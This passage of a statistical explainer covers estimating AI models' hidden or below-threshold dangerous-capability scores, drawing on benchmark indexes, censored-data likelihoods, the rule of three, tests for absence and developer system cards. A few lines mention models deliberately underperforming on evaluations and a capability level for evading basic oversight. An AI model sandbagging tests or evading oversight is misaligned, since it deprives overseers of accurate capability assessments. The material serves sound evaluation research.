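| Biomarkers with a limit | Values hidden in each | Barbehenn and Zhao | zCompositions | Half-minimum | Ideal support points |
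|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.22 | 1.50 | 6.17 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 30% | 1.49 | 1.45 | 5.71 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 50% | 2.30 | 1.98 | 6.07 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 10% | 1.18 | 1.44 | 5.52 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 30% | 1.39 | 1.42 | 5.78 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 50% | 2.68 | 1.98 | 5.97 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.14 | 1.44 | 5.36 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 30% | 1.42 | 1.43 | 5.84 | 0.19 |

When 10% of the values were hidden, the method estimated them almost as accurately as a direct laboratory measurement, which would have had an average squared error of 1. With 30% hidden, it was about as accurate as zCompositions. With half hidden, it was less accurate than zCompositions, and in one setting its error was 35% larger. Half-minimum filling was much less accurate throughout.

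This pattern is discouraging for dangerous-capability results, where half or more of the scores on a test may be hidden. The method was still more accurate across the whole table, because it also corrects the measured values for error. With limits on 30% of the biomarkers and half of those biomarkers' values hidden, its average squared error over all values was 1.02, compared with 1.16 for zCompositions.

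The last column overstates how much better support points could reduce the error, because the ideal version received a list containing every patient's exact profile, which no real method could have, and only had to pick the right one. A second idealised version also received all the true values, but it treated each measurement separately and ignored which ones came from the same patient. Its error was 6.98 in the setting where the first version's was 0.09, so the other biomarkers supply nearly all of the information about a hidden value.

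The simulated data suit the method well in other ways. They have 1,000 rows, the analyst knows the measurement error, and every patient's values come from the same bell-shaped distribution, so no patient resembles the fourth type of AI model. Whether the approach could work for AI depends on whether tests of AI models are as closely related as bile acids are, and whether enough models have taken them.

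### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

AI researchers already have a simpler way of pooling test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, merges scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests that many models take) into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ is

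$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

The fit estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the index is harder to interpret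 than a measure tied to something outside AI, such as how long a task takes a person.

The same formula can fill in a missing score. An analyst estimates a model's capability from the tests it has taken, then uses that estimate to predict its score on the missing one. This requires enough published scores from other models to determine the missing test's difficulty and slope. On average, the formula explained 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. It is less reliable for brand-new benchmarks because most models score near zero on them, which makes estimates of their difficulty uncertain and probably too high.

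The index makes a much stronger assumption than g-modelling does, since it allows only one kind of ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false and adopt it for simplicity. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

Anthropic has its own version of the index and uses it when deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The version in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A model's score is based on whichever benchmarks it has results for, with wider error bars if it has only a few results. The score also depends on which benchmarks Anthropic includes, and Anthropic had few that were hard enough to place its strongest model precisely.

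The index measures general capabilities rather than AI research ability. It bears on one of the two ways to cross the threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI itself. Anthropic reasons that if its models' general capabilities aren't improving faster than before, AI can't be causing such an acceleration. Faster improvement, however, wouldn't prove that AI was the cause. In April, the index did show faster improvement, between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate depending on where the analysts split the trend. Anthropic still judged Mythos Preview to be below the threshold, mainly because in everyday use the model had not seemed close to replacing the company's research staff. Anthropic also interviewed the people involved in the gains and concluded that they came from human research, without significant help from AI.

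By September, the index supported the verdict more directly. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 at 161.98, above the trend from before Mythos Preview but roughly in line with models since then, and concluded that progress had not accelerated further. The index only limits how surprising the model could be, and Anthropic again gave more weight to staff experience.

### Predicting one benchmark from the others

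In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested how well researchers can predict individual scores. They collected 2,604 published scores from 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covers only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model captured most of the differences in scores. The first is general capability, and scores on every benchmark rise with it. The second separates kinds of task, with long-context and coding tests at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other.

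Their predictor, BenchPress, converts scores to logits, gives each model and each benchmark an overall level, and then adds a correction based on two factors. The researchers hid a random half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 percentage points.

Predictions with such an error would be useful for many below-threshold reports, because they could easily distinguish a model that narrowly missed a 60% threshold from one that scored 20%. BenchPress could also predict the scores of new models. For each of 27 models, the researchers trained it only on models released earlier, then revealed a few of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These figures understate the prediction error because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 published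 scores and the researchers reveal ten, 40% of the errors are automatically zero.

In the same study, prediction errors were larger for benchmarks that few models had taken, that had widely varying scores, or that had no closely related benchmark in the set. Predictions also got worse when the researchers removed the models most similar to the target model or trained only on old models. Removing all the other models from the target's company made no clear difference.

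Dangerous-capability tests have most of these problems. Many are private, a developer may run one on only a few of its own models, and the models that matter most are the newest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos dropped any benchmark with fewer than eight scores, a rule that would exclude many dangerous-capability tests. An outsider's typical error on such a test is therefore likely to be larger than 4.6 points. A developer is in a better position because it can add private results and unreleased versions of its models to the table of scores.

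The 4.6-point figure comes from published scores that researchers hid at random. Scores that a developer withholds may be unusual in ways that the published ones don't reveal.

A language model can also make the prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models, and its median error was 3.50 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.70 points without them. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from memorized published results.

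Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, asked Claude to estimate an AI system's accuracy from its name, some public facts and a few sample questions. On seven older benchmarks, the estimates explained 50% to 89% of the differences between systems. On eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, estimates made without sample questions ranked the systems little better than sorting them by release date did.

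Shan and colleagues also report that Claude's estimate, made before any answers are graded, is about as accurate as a score based on four to eight graded answers. A developer could learn more by running a small part of the test.

### Do dangerous skills follow general ability?

A model's general test results may help predict its dangerous capabilities because dangerous work draws on ordinary skills. A model that reads papers, writes code and plans experiments well will usually be more helpful with a weapon than one that doesn't. Anthropic warns that its automated biology tests may miss risks from general improvements that make all biological research more productive. In that case, general test results might help reveal a danger that the dangerous-capability test misses.

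Cybersecurity shows how far a specific skill can depart from the general trend. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and tries to turn them into working attacks. The table compares three models' results on this test with their scores on Anthropic's index.

| Model | Anthropic's index | Working attacks in 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 221 (88.4%) |
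| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 131 (52.4%) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 245 (98.0%) |

Opus 5 is about halfway between the other two on the index. If general ability determined this skill, the curve that Ho and colleagues use would put Opus 5 at about 95%, but the true figure is 43 points lower. The index's error bars are wide enough that Opus 5 could be the weakest of the three, but even then, no one could predict such a large difference from the index.

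The gap is also specific to exploiting flaws. Opus 5 reached at least partial success in 87.2% of attempts, close to the 90.0% for Mythos 5, but it finished far fewer attacks. In a second test, on open-source software, the three models found flaws at almost the same rate, between 78.7% and 80.0%, but Opus 5 achieved the most serious kind of attack on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 17 for Mythos 5.1. A prediction based on general ability would have been accurate for finding flaws but badly wrong for exploiting them.

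The evidence on AI research is more mixed. Anthropic described Opus 5's AI research abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5, which fits their similar index scores. But Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, the test of diagnosing engineering problems, although Anthropic suspects this is due to a quirk of the test. A single number for "AI research ability" would also hide differences between tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found Mythos 5.1 particularly strong at a contest in training a small language model quickly, but the model was still below expert level on tasks that called for research judgement.

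BenchPress's second factor might help with some of these differences. CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, is among the five benchmarks closest to the mathematics and web-search end of that factor, so a model's scores in those areas help predict its CyberGym score beyond what its general level predicts. But CyberGym resembles the stage of the work at which Anthropic's three models were nearly equal, and no one has shown that public benchmarks can predict performance at the later stage.

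General scores are most useful for estimating dangerous skills that have risen and fallen with those scores in other models, and for spotting results that don't fit. If Anthropic had reported only that Opus 5 was below 60% on the Firefox test, an analyst could have noticed that the result was surprisingly low for such a capable model. But the analyst couldn't have told whether the cause was a real gap in skill, poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance on that one test.

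## What can be estimated when every result is below the threshold?

All the methods described so far need some published scores. For a dangerous ability that no model has yet reached, there may be none, because every developer reports only that its model scored below the threshold. If all ten results in the ten-model example were reported as "below 0.60", the average of the hidden scores could be anything from 0 to just under 0.60, and none of the methods could narrow that range without outside information.

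### Why the methods stop working

Regression on order statistics has no points to fit a line to when no scores are reported, but software may return a number anyway. The statsmodels version falls back to substituting half the limit, which would give 0.30 for all ten models. *Modeling Variables with a Detection Limit Using a Truncated Normal Distribution with Censoring* (Williams, Kim and Crespi, 2019) cites an earlier finding that this substitution is substantially biased unless fewer than 10% of the values are below the limit, and here all of them are.

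Maximum likelihood fails in a less obvious way. If none of the $n$ values is reported, only the factors for hidden scores remain in the likelihood, and it becomes

$$L(\mu,\sigma)=\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{n}$$

which is the probability that all $n$ models fall below the limit. Lowering the whole curve always makes this more probable, so the likelihood keeps rising as $\mu$ falls and has no maximum. The table shows this for ten models, with $\sigma$ kept at 0.233, the estimate from the original example.

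| Median score implied by $\mu$ | Probability that all ten models fall below 0.60 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.001 |
| 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 0.30 | 0.987 |
| 0.24 | 0.9997 |

A program that maximizes the likelihood will keep lowering $\mu$ until a built-in rule stops it, so the estimate depends on that rule. The spread $\sigma$ is just as uncertain, because the likelihood depends only on the ratio $(c-\mu)/\sigma$. Ten models clustered tightly around 0.58 can fit the results exactly as well as ten scattered widely around 0.10.

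Restricting scores to non-negative values doesn't help. Williams and colleagues developed a method for quantities that can't be negative, using vision tests in which some patients can't make out even the easiest pattern, so their results are known only to lie between 0 and the test's lower limit of 0.61. The method cuts the bell curve off at zero and rescales the rest. If every result is below the limit, the likelihood still has no maximum, because the curve can always be concentrated a little closer to zero.

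Nonparametric g-modelling has a similar problem. As in the example with the fourth type of model, different low abilities produce almost the same verdicts, so the estimate can put its weight almost anywhere well below the limit. Results on other tests don't help either, because an analyst needs some scores on this test to work out how it relates to the others.

The ten below-threshold results put an upper limit on the share of similar models that would score above 0.60. If that share were more than 26%, the probability of ten results in a row below the threshold would be under 5%. The calculation assumes that the ten models are like a random sample of some larger group, and it doesn't show how far below 0.60 they are.

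A Bayesian analysis always produces an estimate, but here the prior supplies most of it. If $p(s)$ is the prior for a model's score $s$, then after a report that the score is below $c$, the distribution becomes

$$p(s\mid\text{below }c)=\frac{p(s)}{P(S<c)}\quad\text{for }s<c$$

A report that a result is below the threshold rules out all scores above the threshold and scales up the probabilities of the remaining scores by a constant factor. An analyst who thought a score of 0.50 was twice as likely as 0.20 before the report will still think so afterwards.

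Suppose three analysts estimate a model's score from the same report. The first starts by treating all scores from 0 to 1 as equally likely and gets 0.30. The second expects high scores, with a prior that rises in proportion to the score, and gets 0.40. The third expects low scores, with a prior that falls linearly to zero at a score of 1, and gets 0.26. Below-threshold results for nine more models wouldn't settle the disagreement. An estimate can still be useful if its prior is based on good evidence, but readers should then judge the estimate by that evidence.

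### A small ability or none at all

Some models may have no ability on a task, just as a water sample may contain no solvent. The difference between a small ability and none matters for safety because a small ability may be enough for a user who can try many times, and it is a sign that the next model may have more. There is no such sign when the ability is absent, although abilities sometimes rise suddenly from near zero.

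Statisticians can allow for both cases with a mixture model. Suppose a share $q$ of models can't do the task at all and always score 0, while the logarithms of the other models' scores follow a bell curve. The probability of a hidden result is then

$$P(\text{below }c)=q+(1-q)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

A reported score can come only from a model with some ability, so it contributes $1-q$ times the height of the curve.

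When every result is below the threshold, very different mixtures of models with no ability and models with some ability fit the data equally well. For example, a 0.95 probability of falling below the threshold could mean that 90% of models have no ability and half of the rest fall below it, or that every model has some ability and 95% of them fall below it.

Reported scores help because they show the upper part of the score distribution for AI models that can do the task. If that distribution implies that few such models score below the threshold, but many results are below it, the statistical model counts the extra results as true zeros.

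In the original ten-model example, with four published scores, the best-fitting mixture has $q$ at about 0.51, which means that about five of the six hidden models have no ability and the sixth falls a little short of 0.60. The average for all ten is then 0.34, compared with 0.59 for maximum likelihood without true zeros. But the mixture makes the data only about 1.2 times as probable as the model without true zeros does, and it has an extra parameter, so four scores aren't enough to choose between the two. Dozens of scores might be enough if the models with some ability do follow a bell curve.

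### What makes an estimate possible again

One published score from another model on the same test is enough to give the likelihood a maximum. If one of the ten models had a known score of 0.62, the fitted curve could not keep moving toward lower scores, because 0.62 would become less and less probable. But the result would depend heavily on that one score, and regression on order statistics needs at least two. Published scores from below the threshold are more useful, because they cover the part of the distribution for which the verdicts give no scores.

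A second, lower limit also helps, even if no developer publishes a score. Suppose all ten models are below 0.60 and six of them are also below 0.40. Their average must then lie between 0.16 and 0.48, a range about half as wide as before. Maximum likelihood now puts the typical model at about 0.40, but it still can't estimate the spread, because with no model above 0.60, a narrower curve around 0.40 always fits better. If one of the ten had passed 0.60, with three between the limits and six below 0.40, the counts alone would be enough to estimate both the spread and the median, which would be 0.36.

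Publishing the score itself would be even better, but a developer worried about revealing too much could publish a range instead. If the range were 0.40 to 0.50, an analyst who used the midpoint would be off by at most 0.05.

### Google DeepMind's tracked capability levels

Google DeepMind's main capability thresholds are its critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026, version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a kind of second threshold, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a company post updated that month, that the new levels are meant to help the company notice less extreme risks sooner.

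One of the two tracked levels concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it by helping people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm. The other concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning the ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of the model's own deployment.

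If the two CBRN levels lay on one scale, verdicts on both would show whether a model was below both, between them or above both. A model below the tracked level could not then have narrowly missed the critical level. Before April, outsiders had no tracked-level verdict, so they could not rule out a near miss this way.

But Google DeepMind defines both levels in words, without scores, so an analyst can't use the tracked level in a calculation as the example used 0.40. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, points out that the CBRN levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that the framework doesn't explain the difference in practice. The stealth level isn't a lower limit for any critical level, because the critical levels in its category concern speeding up or automating AI research. Cyberattacks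 and harmful manipulation have no tracked level.

Results from August 2026 also cast doubt on the idea of a single scale. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the model card for one of the company's cheaper models, reports that the model reached neither the tracked nor the critical level for CBRN. The model did reach the alert threshold for the critical level, which the framework places "marginally earlier" than the critical level itself. If there were a single scale, a model that far along it should already have passed the tracked level.

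The card's reasons are hard to reconcile if both levels measure the same ability. On the critical level, Google DeepMind reports that some experts obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios it tested, though average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model to get certain details. On the tracked level, it reports that the model lacked the expert knowledge and practical depth to complete the harmful projects of most concern. The two assessments may have used different scenarios, or the alert threshold may be lower than the framework suggests. Either way, an analyst who treated the tracked level as a lower limit would conclude that the model was far from the critical level, when it had already triggered the alert for that level.

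The alert thresholds are more useful as a second limit. Gemini 3.7 Flash crossed them for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks but not for harmful manipulation or AI research. The model was judged to be below the critical level in all four areas, but it is probably closer to that level in the first two. Comparisons over time are less reliable because the framework lets the company move an alert threshold if a model reaches it and still seems far from the critical level.

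More pairs of verdicts should show whether the CBRN result was unusual. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the critical and tracked levels separately for CBRN weapons and for loss of control.

### Filling in a score from an earlier model

Developers sometimes infer missing results from another model. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026) bases its verdict mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not reached any critical level. The company judged that 3.6 Flash was not materially more capable than 3.1 Pro in the relevant areas, and was therefore also unlikely to reach one. It ran additional tests for cyberattacks, where earlier models had passed the alert threshold.

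The same card lists large gains on some general benchmarks. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9%, compared with 42.6% for 3.1 Pro. The critical levels for AI research require far more, such as automating the work of a whole research team, so these gains don't refute the verdict. But without scores on the dangerous-capability tests, readers can't check the judgement that nothing relevant had changed.

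OpenAI published enough scores for a small trial of this approach. Suppose it had reported only that GPT-6 Astra was below the threshold on three of its tests for Critical capability in biology. On the first, a model receives 5,000 variants of the gene-therapy virus with their measured results and predicts how well 1,100 others will assemble. On the second, it receives measurements for about half of 411 mutations of a human protein and predicts the rest. On the third, it predicts how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells using receptor proteins from various mammals.

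The table compares two ways of filling in the hidden scores. One uses half the threshold and the other uses the score of the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's scores are the best that OpenAI reported for any version.

| Test | Score threshold | Half the threshold | Sol's score | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-therapy virus | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
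| Bat coronaviruses | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Average error | | 0.134 | 0.040 | |

Sol's scores were much closer on average. Half the threshold was least accurate for the gene-therapy virus, where it gives 0.30, almost the same as the 0.288 that OpenAI reports for a simple method based on a freely available protein model. Using 0.30 as Astra's score would imply that Astra was hardly better than that method.

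The fourth Critical test isn't in the table because lower scores are better on it, so a score of half the threshold would be well past it.

Three tests are very little evidence that an earlier model's scores are generally a good substitute. Both methods gave the same estimate for the human protein, and about 80% of Sol's advantage came from the gene-therapy virus alone. All three tests also involve the same two models from the same developer, so they are closer to one comparison than to three. Some of the differences are also small. On the coronavirus test, Astra's ordinary and helpful-only versions differed by 0.03, compared with Sol's error of 0.02.

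On two older tests that OpenAI is retiring, Sol's scores were also closer to Astra's than half the threshold was. On protein binding, Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0.0%, while half the threshold was 15%. On DNA design, Sol scored 13.7% and Astra 11.27%, while half the threshold was 45%. But an earlier model's score isn't a safe lower bound for its successor's, since Astra did worse than Sol on both tests and very slightly worse on the gene-therapy virus.

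The approach also requires the earlier model's score to be public. Two of the three tests in the table were new, and a developer that withheld a new model's score on such a test would probably not publish the earlier model's either.

Even with the earlier score, the estimate will be far too low if the new model is much more capable than the earlier one, which is when an accurate estimate matters most. OpenAI reports in the same system card that the UK AI Security Institute found such a leap in mathematics between Sol and Astra. The institute estimated that, without writing out its reasoning, Sol could solve 3.6-minute competition problems half the time, and Astra could do the same with 30.9-minute problems. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems before, but if Astra's figure is right, an estimate copied from Sol would have been too low by a factor of more than eight.

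## What does a score of zero reveal?

A score of zero, meaning the model failed every attempt, is more informative than "below 0.60", provided the report includes the number of attempts. Ten failures in a row would be surprising if the model usually succeeded, and a thousand in a row would be surprising even if it succeeded only 1% of the time.

### The upper limit after no successes

Suppose a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the success rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

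$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For large $n$, the limit is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Failures, with no successes | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 34.8% | 42.9% |
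| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Astra failed all seven challenges in the Elite category, the hardest in Irregular's FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware. The first row applies to this result, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 35%. A model that solves a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about once in 17 tries. The true rate could also be zero, since the calculation gives only an upper limit. To rule out a rate of 1%, a tester would need 299 attempts without a success.

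### Seven tasks are not seven attempts

The formula treats the attempts as repetitions of the same task, but the seven Elite challenges are different tasks. The 35% is therefore a limit on the share of Elite-type challenges that Astra could solve, not on its success rate at any particular one, and it holds only if the seven resemble a random sample of such challenges. If Irregular tried each challenge once, each failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95% on that challenge. OpenAI's summary of the results doesn't give the number of attempts per challenge.

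More attempts at the same seven challenges would be less informative than the formula suggests. Suppose Irregular had run Astra ten times on each challenge and it had failed all 70 attempts. The formula would give a limit of 4.2%. But if a model solves each challenge either almost every time or almost never, the last nine attempts at each one add almost no information, and the limit on the share of solvable challenges stays near 35%.

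Kaur discusses a standard correction for such groups, the design effect, which is $1+(m-1)\rho$ for $m$ attempts per group. The term $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten attempts per challenge and $\rho=0.1$, the design effect is 1.9, so the 70 attempts count as about 37 independent ones and the limit rises to roughly 8%. These figures are rough because the correction is an approximation and the tester has to estimate $\rho$. A more careful approach models tasks and attempts separately. The UK AI Security Institute designed its HiBayES framework to do this even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

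Expert testing raises a similar problem. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, Kaur counts this as one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different expert, or at least with nothing carried over from the first.

### Users who try thousands of times

A model with a low success rate can still be dangerous if users can keep trying. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten challenges at least once. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% and solved six of the ten at least once.

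The effect is much larger for rare successes. Suppose a model fails 299 times in a row, and the tester can therefore rule out success rates above 1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, a user who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of at least one success.

The same formula shows how much testing a given number of user attempts requires. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any success in $B$ attempts is below $\epsilon$, a tester needs

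$$n=B\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}$$

failures and no successes. For a user who makes 1,000 attempts, that means 4,322 failures to show that the chance is below 50%, and about 298,000 to show that it is below 1%. A tester who makes only as many attempts as the user can rule out nothing except a chance above 95%.

A success rate of one in a thousand is more worrying in cybersecurity than in most of biology, because a user can more easily recognise a success. An attacker can run a program and see at once whether it breaks into the target. Someone with a thousand designs for a biological agent, one of which would work, would have to test them in a laboratory to find it.

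### When can a tester conclude that a capability is absent?

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of absence as a hypothesis test. The tester first picks a threshold rate $p_0$ that would matter for safety, then runs $n$ independent trials and checks whether $k$ successes are few enough to conclude that the true rate is below $p_0$. Failing to find the capability isn't enough, because a short test would usually miss it even if the model had it.

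The paper derives exact tests for this, which don't rely on large-sample approximations. To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 1%, an exact test requires 299 trials if the model never succeeds and 473 if it succeeds once. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials, so a tester who plans for only 299 might be unable to conclude that its rate is below 1%.

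A test is underpowered if it is too small to have a good chance of reaching the right conclusion. Fifty trials cannot show that a model's success rate is below 1%, because even if the model fails all 50, the upper limit on that rate is 5.8%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published results and found that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered for the policy claims that accompany them. In such cases, the developer may be right that the capability is absent, but ran too few trials to show it.

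Sequential testing can reduce the number of trials needed. The tester compares two possible success rates after every trial and stops when the evidence for one is strong enough, rather than fixing the number of trials in advance. Suppose the two rates are 1%, which would be dangerous, and 0.1%, which would be acceptable. Each failure is $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.009, times as likely at the lower rate, and each success is ten times as likely at the higher one. Starting from 1, the tester multiplies a running ratio by $0.999/0.99$ after each failure and divides it by 10 after each success. If the standard is a 5% chance of error in either direction, the tester accepts the lower rate when the ratio reaches 19 and the higher rate when it falls to 1/19. If every trial fails, the tester can accept the lower rate after 326 trials.

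A fixed test that meets the same standard needs 628 trials and allows up to two successes. For a model with a true rate of 0.1%, the sequential test takes about 400 trials on average, roughly a third fewer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that it takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

Testing for more capabilities makes it more likely that at least one will be wrongly judged absent, because each such judgment could be wrong. The Bonferroni correction, one of several in the paper, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, each test is allowed a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%, so ruling out a 1% success rate takes 528 failures without a success instead of 299.

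*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends lenient corrections because strict ones can hide real risks. The two recommendations are compatible. That paper covers studies that test whether a model makes people more capable of harm. These studies usually start by assuming no effect, so a strict correction makes a danger harder to detect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test starts from the opposite assumption, so a strict correction makes a model harder to clear. When a study finds no significant effect, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter.

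### Would the test have found the capability?

All these limits describe a success rate under the test's conditions, including the elicitation, so it helps to ask how likely the whole procedure is to detect the capability in a model that has it.

Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and let $d$ be the probability that the test would detect it. If a model without the capability never passes, the probability that it is present after a negative result is

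$$P(\text{capable}\mid\text{negative})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}$$

With a prior of 0.3, a negative result lowers the probability to 4% if $d$ is 0.9, but only to 18% if $d$ is 0.5. A second negative result with $d$ at 0.5 would lower it to 10% if the two tests miss capable models for unrelated reasons. If both tests use the same weak prompt, the second result may barely lower the probability.

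To judge how low the probability of danger needs to be, Kaur compares how bad the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, release makes sense only if the odds that the model is dangerous are at most 1 to 100. With a prior probability of 0.3 that the model is dangerous, a single negative result would justify release only if the test detects at least about 98% of capable models.

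A tester can estimate $d$ with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. If the procedure detects the capability in the reference model nine times in ten, $d$ is about 0.9 for similar models. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but that almost none report the detection rate. The estimate will be too high if the new model deliberately fails tests and the reference model doesn't.

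A model can pass some tests without having the capability, for instance by recalling a published answer. Failing such a test is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because models with and without it pass at more similar rates. If capable models pass 90% of the time and others pass 10%, a failure lowers a 30% prior probability of capability to about 5%. If the others pass 85% of the time, a failure lowers that probability only to 22%.

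### Tests at several levels of danger

Developers usually run tests of varying difficulty and look at the most dangerous thing the model managed to do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes this result as a lower bound on capability and notes that nobody can be certain how far the true capability exceeds it. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) offer a way to calculate how far such a bound is likely to fall below the true capability.

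They place all dangers on a single scale. A model's true level is $y_t$, and the estimate $\hat y$ is the highest level at which some test detects a danger. A function $r(u)$ describes how sensitive the tests are around level $u$. Tests above the model's true level always fail. The probability that the estimate is no higher than $y$ is then

$$F(y)=\exp\left(-\int_y^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between $y$ and the true level. The more sensitive those tests are, the less likely they are to all miss.

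Suppose the true level is 8, the threshold is 6, and the sensitivity is 0.5 at every level. The chance that no test detects a danger above the threshold is $e^{-0.5\times 2}$, or 37%, and on average the estimate is about 2 points too low. If the sensitivity were 2, that chance would be 2%. If nobody had written tests for levels between 6 and 8, it would be 100%, however good the easier tests were.

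Models that have just crossed a threshold are the hardest to detect. With a sensitivity of 0.5, a model at 6.2 has a 90% chance of appearing to be below the threshold of 6. By the same rule of three, a model has a 95% chance of being detected only if it is at least about $3/r$ above the threshold, where $r$ is the sensitivity. Even with a sensitivity of 2, that is 1.5 points.

The formula is more useful for comparing sets of tests than for correcting a particular result. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity is usually difficult to measure, and real dangers don't all lie on one scale. The formula also assumes that a model always fails tests above its true level, but a model can pass such a test through a leak or a lucky guess.

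### Why zero gives no estimate of ability

Item response theory, a method from psychology and education, separates a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook, presents it as a model for AI evaluation. The usual formula is the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use for benchmarks, but each question $j$ has its own difficulty $b_j$ and steepness $a_j$. If a model of ability $\theta$ gets every question wrong, the likelihood is the product of the failure probabilities:

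$$L(\theta)=\prod_j\frac{1}{1+e^{a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

When a model scores zero, the likelihood keeps rising as $\theta$ falls, so the best-fitting ability is minus infinity, as it is when all results are below the threshold. This table shows the problem for seven equally difficult questions with a steepness of 1.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of solving one question | Chance of failing all seven |
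|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.8% |
| −2 | 12% | 41% |
| −4 | 1.8% | 88% |
| −6 | 0.25% | 98% |

A score of zero makes the first row unlikely but barely distinguishes the last two, even though their success rates differ by a factor of seven. An analyst can still give an upper limit on ability. Here the limit is −0.63, at which the model would have a 35% chance of solving each question.

One success on an easier question is enough to give a finite estimate. FrontierCyber has three easier categories, and on these the two OpenAI models look very different:

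| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
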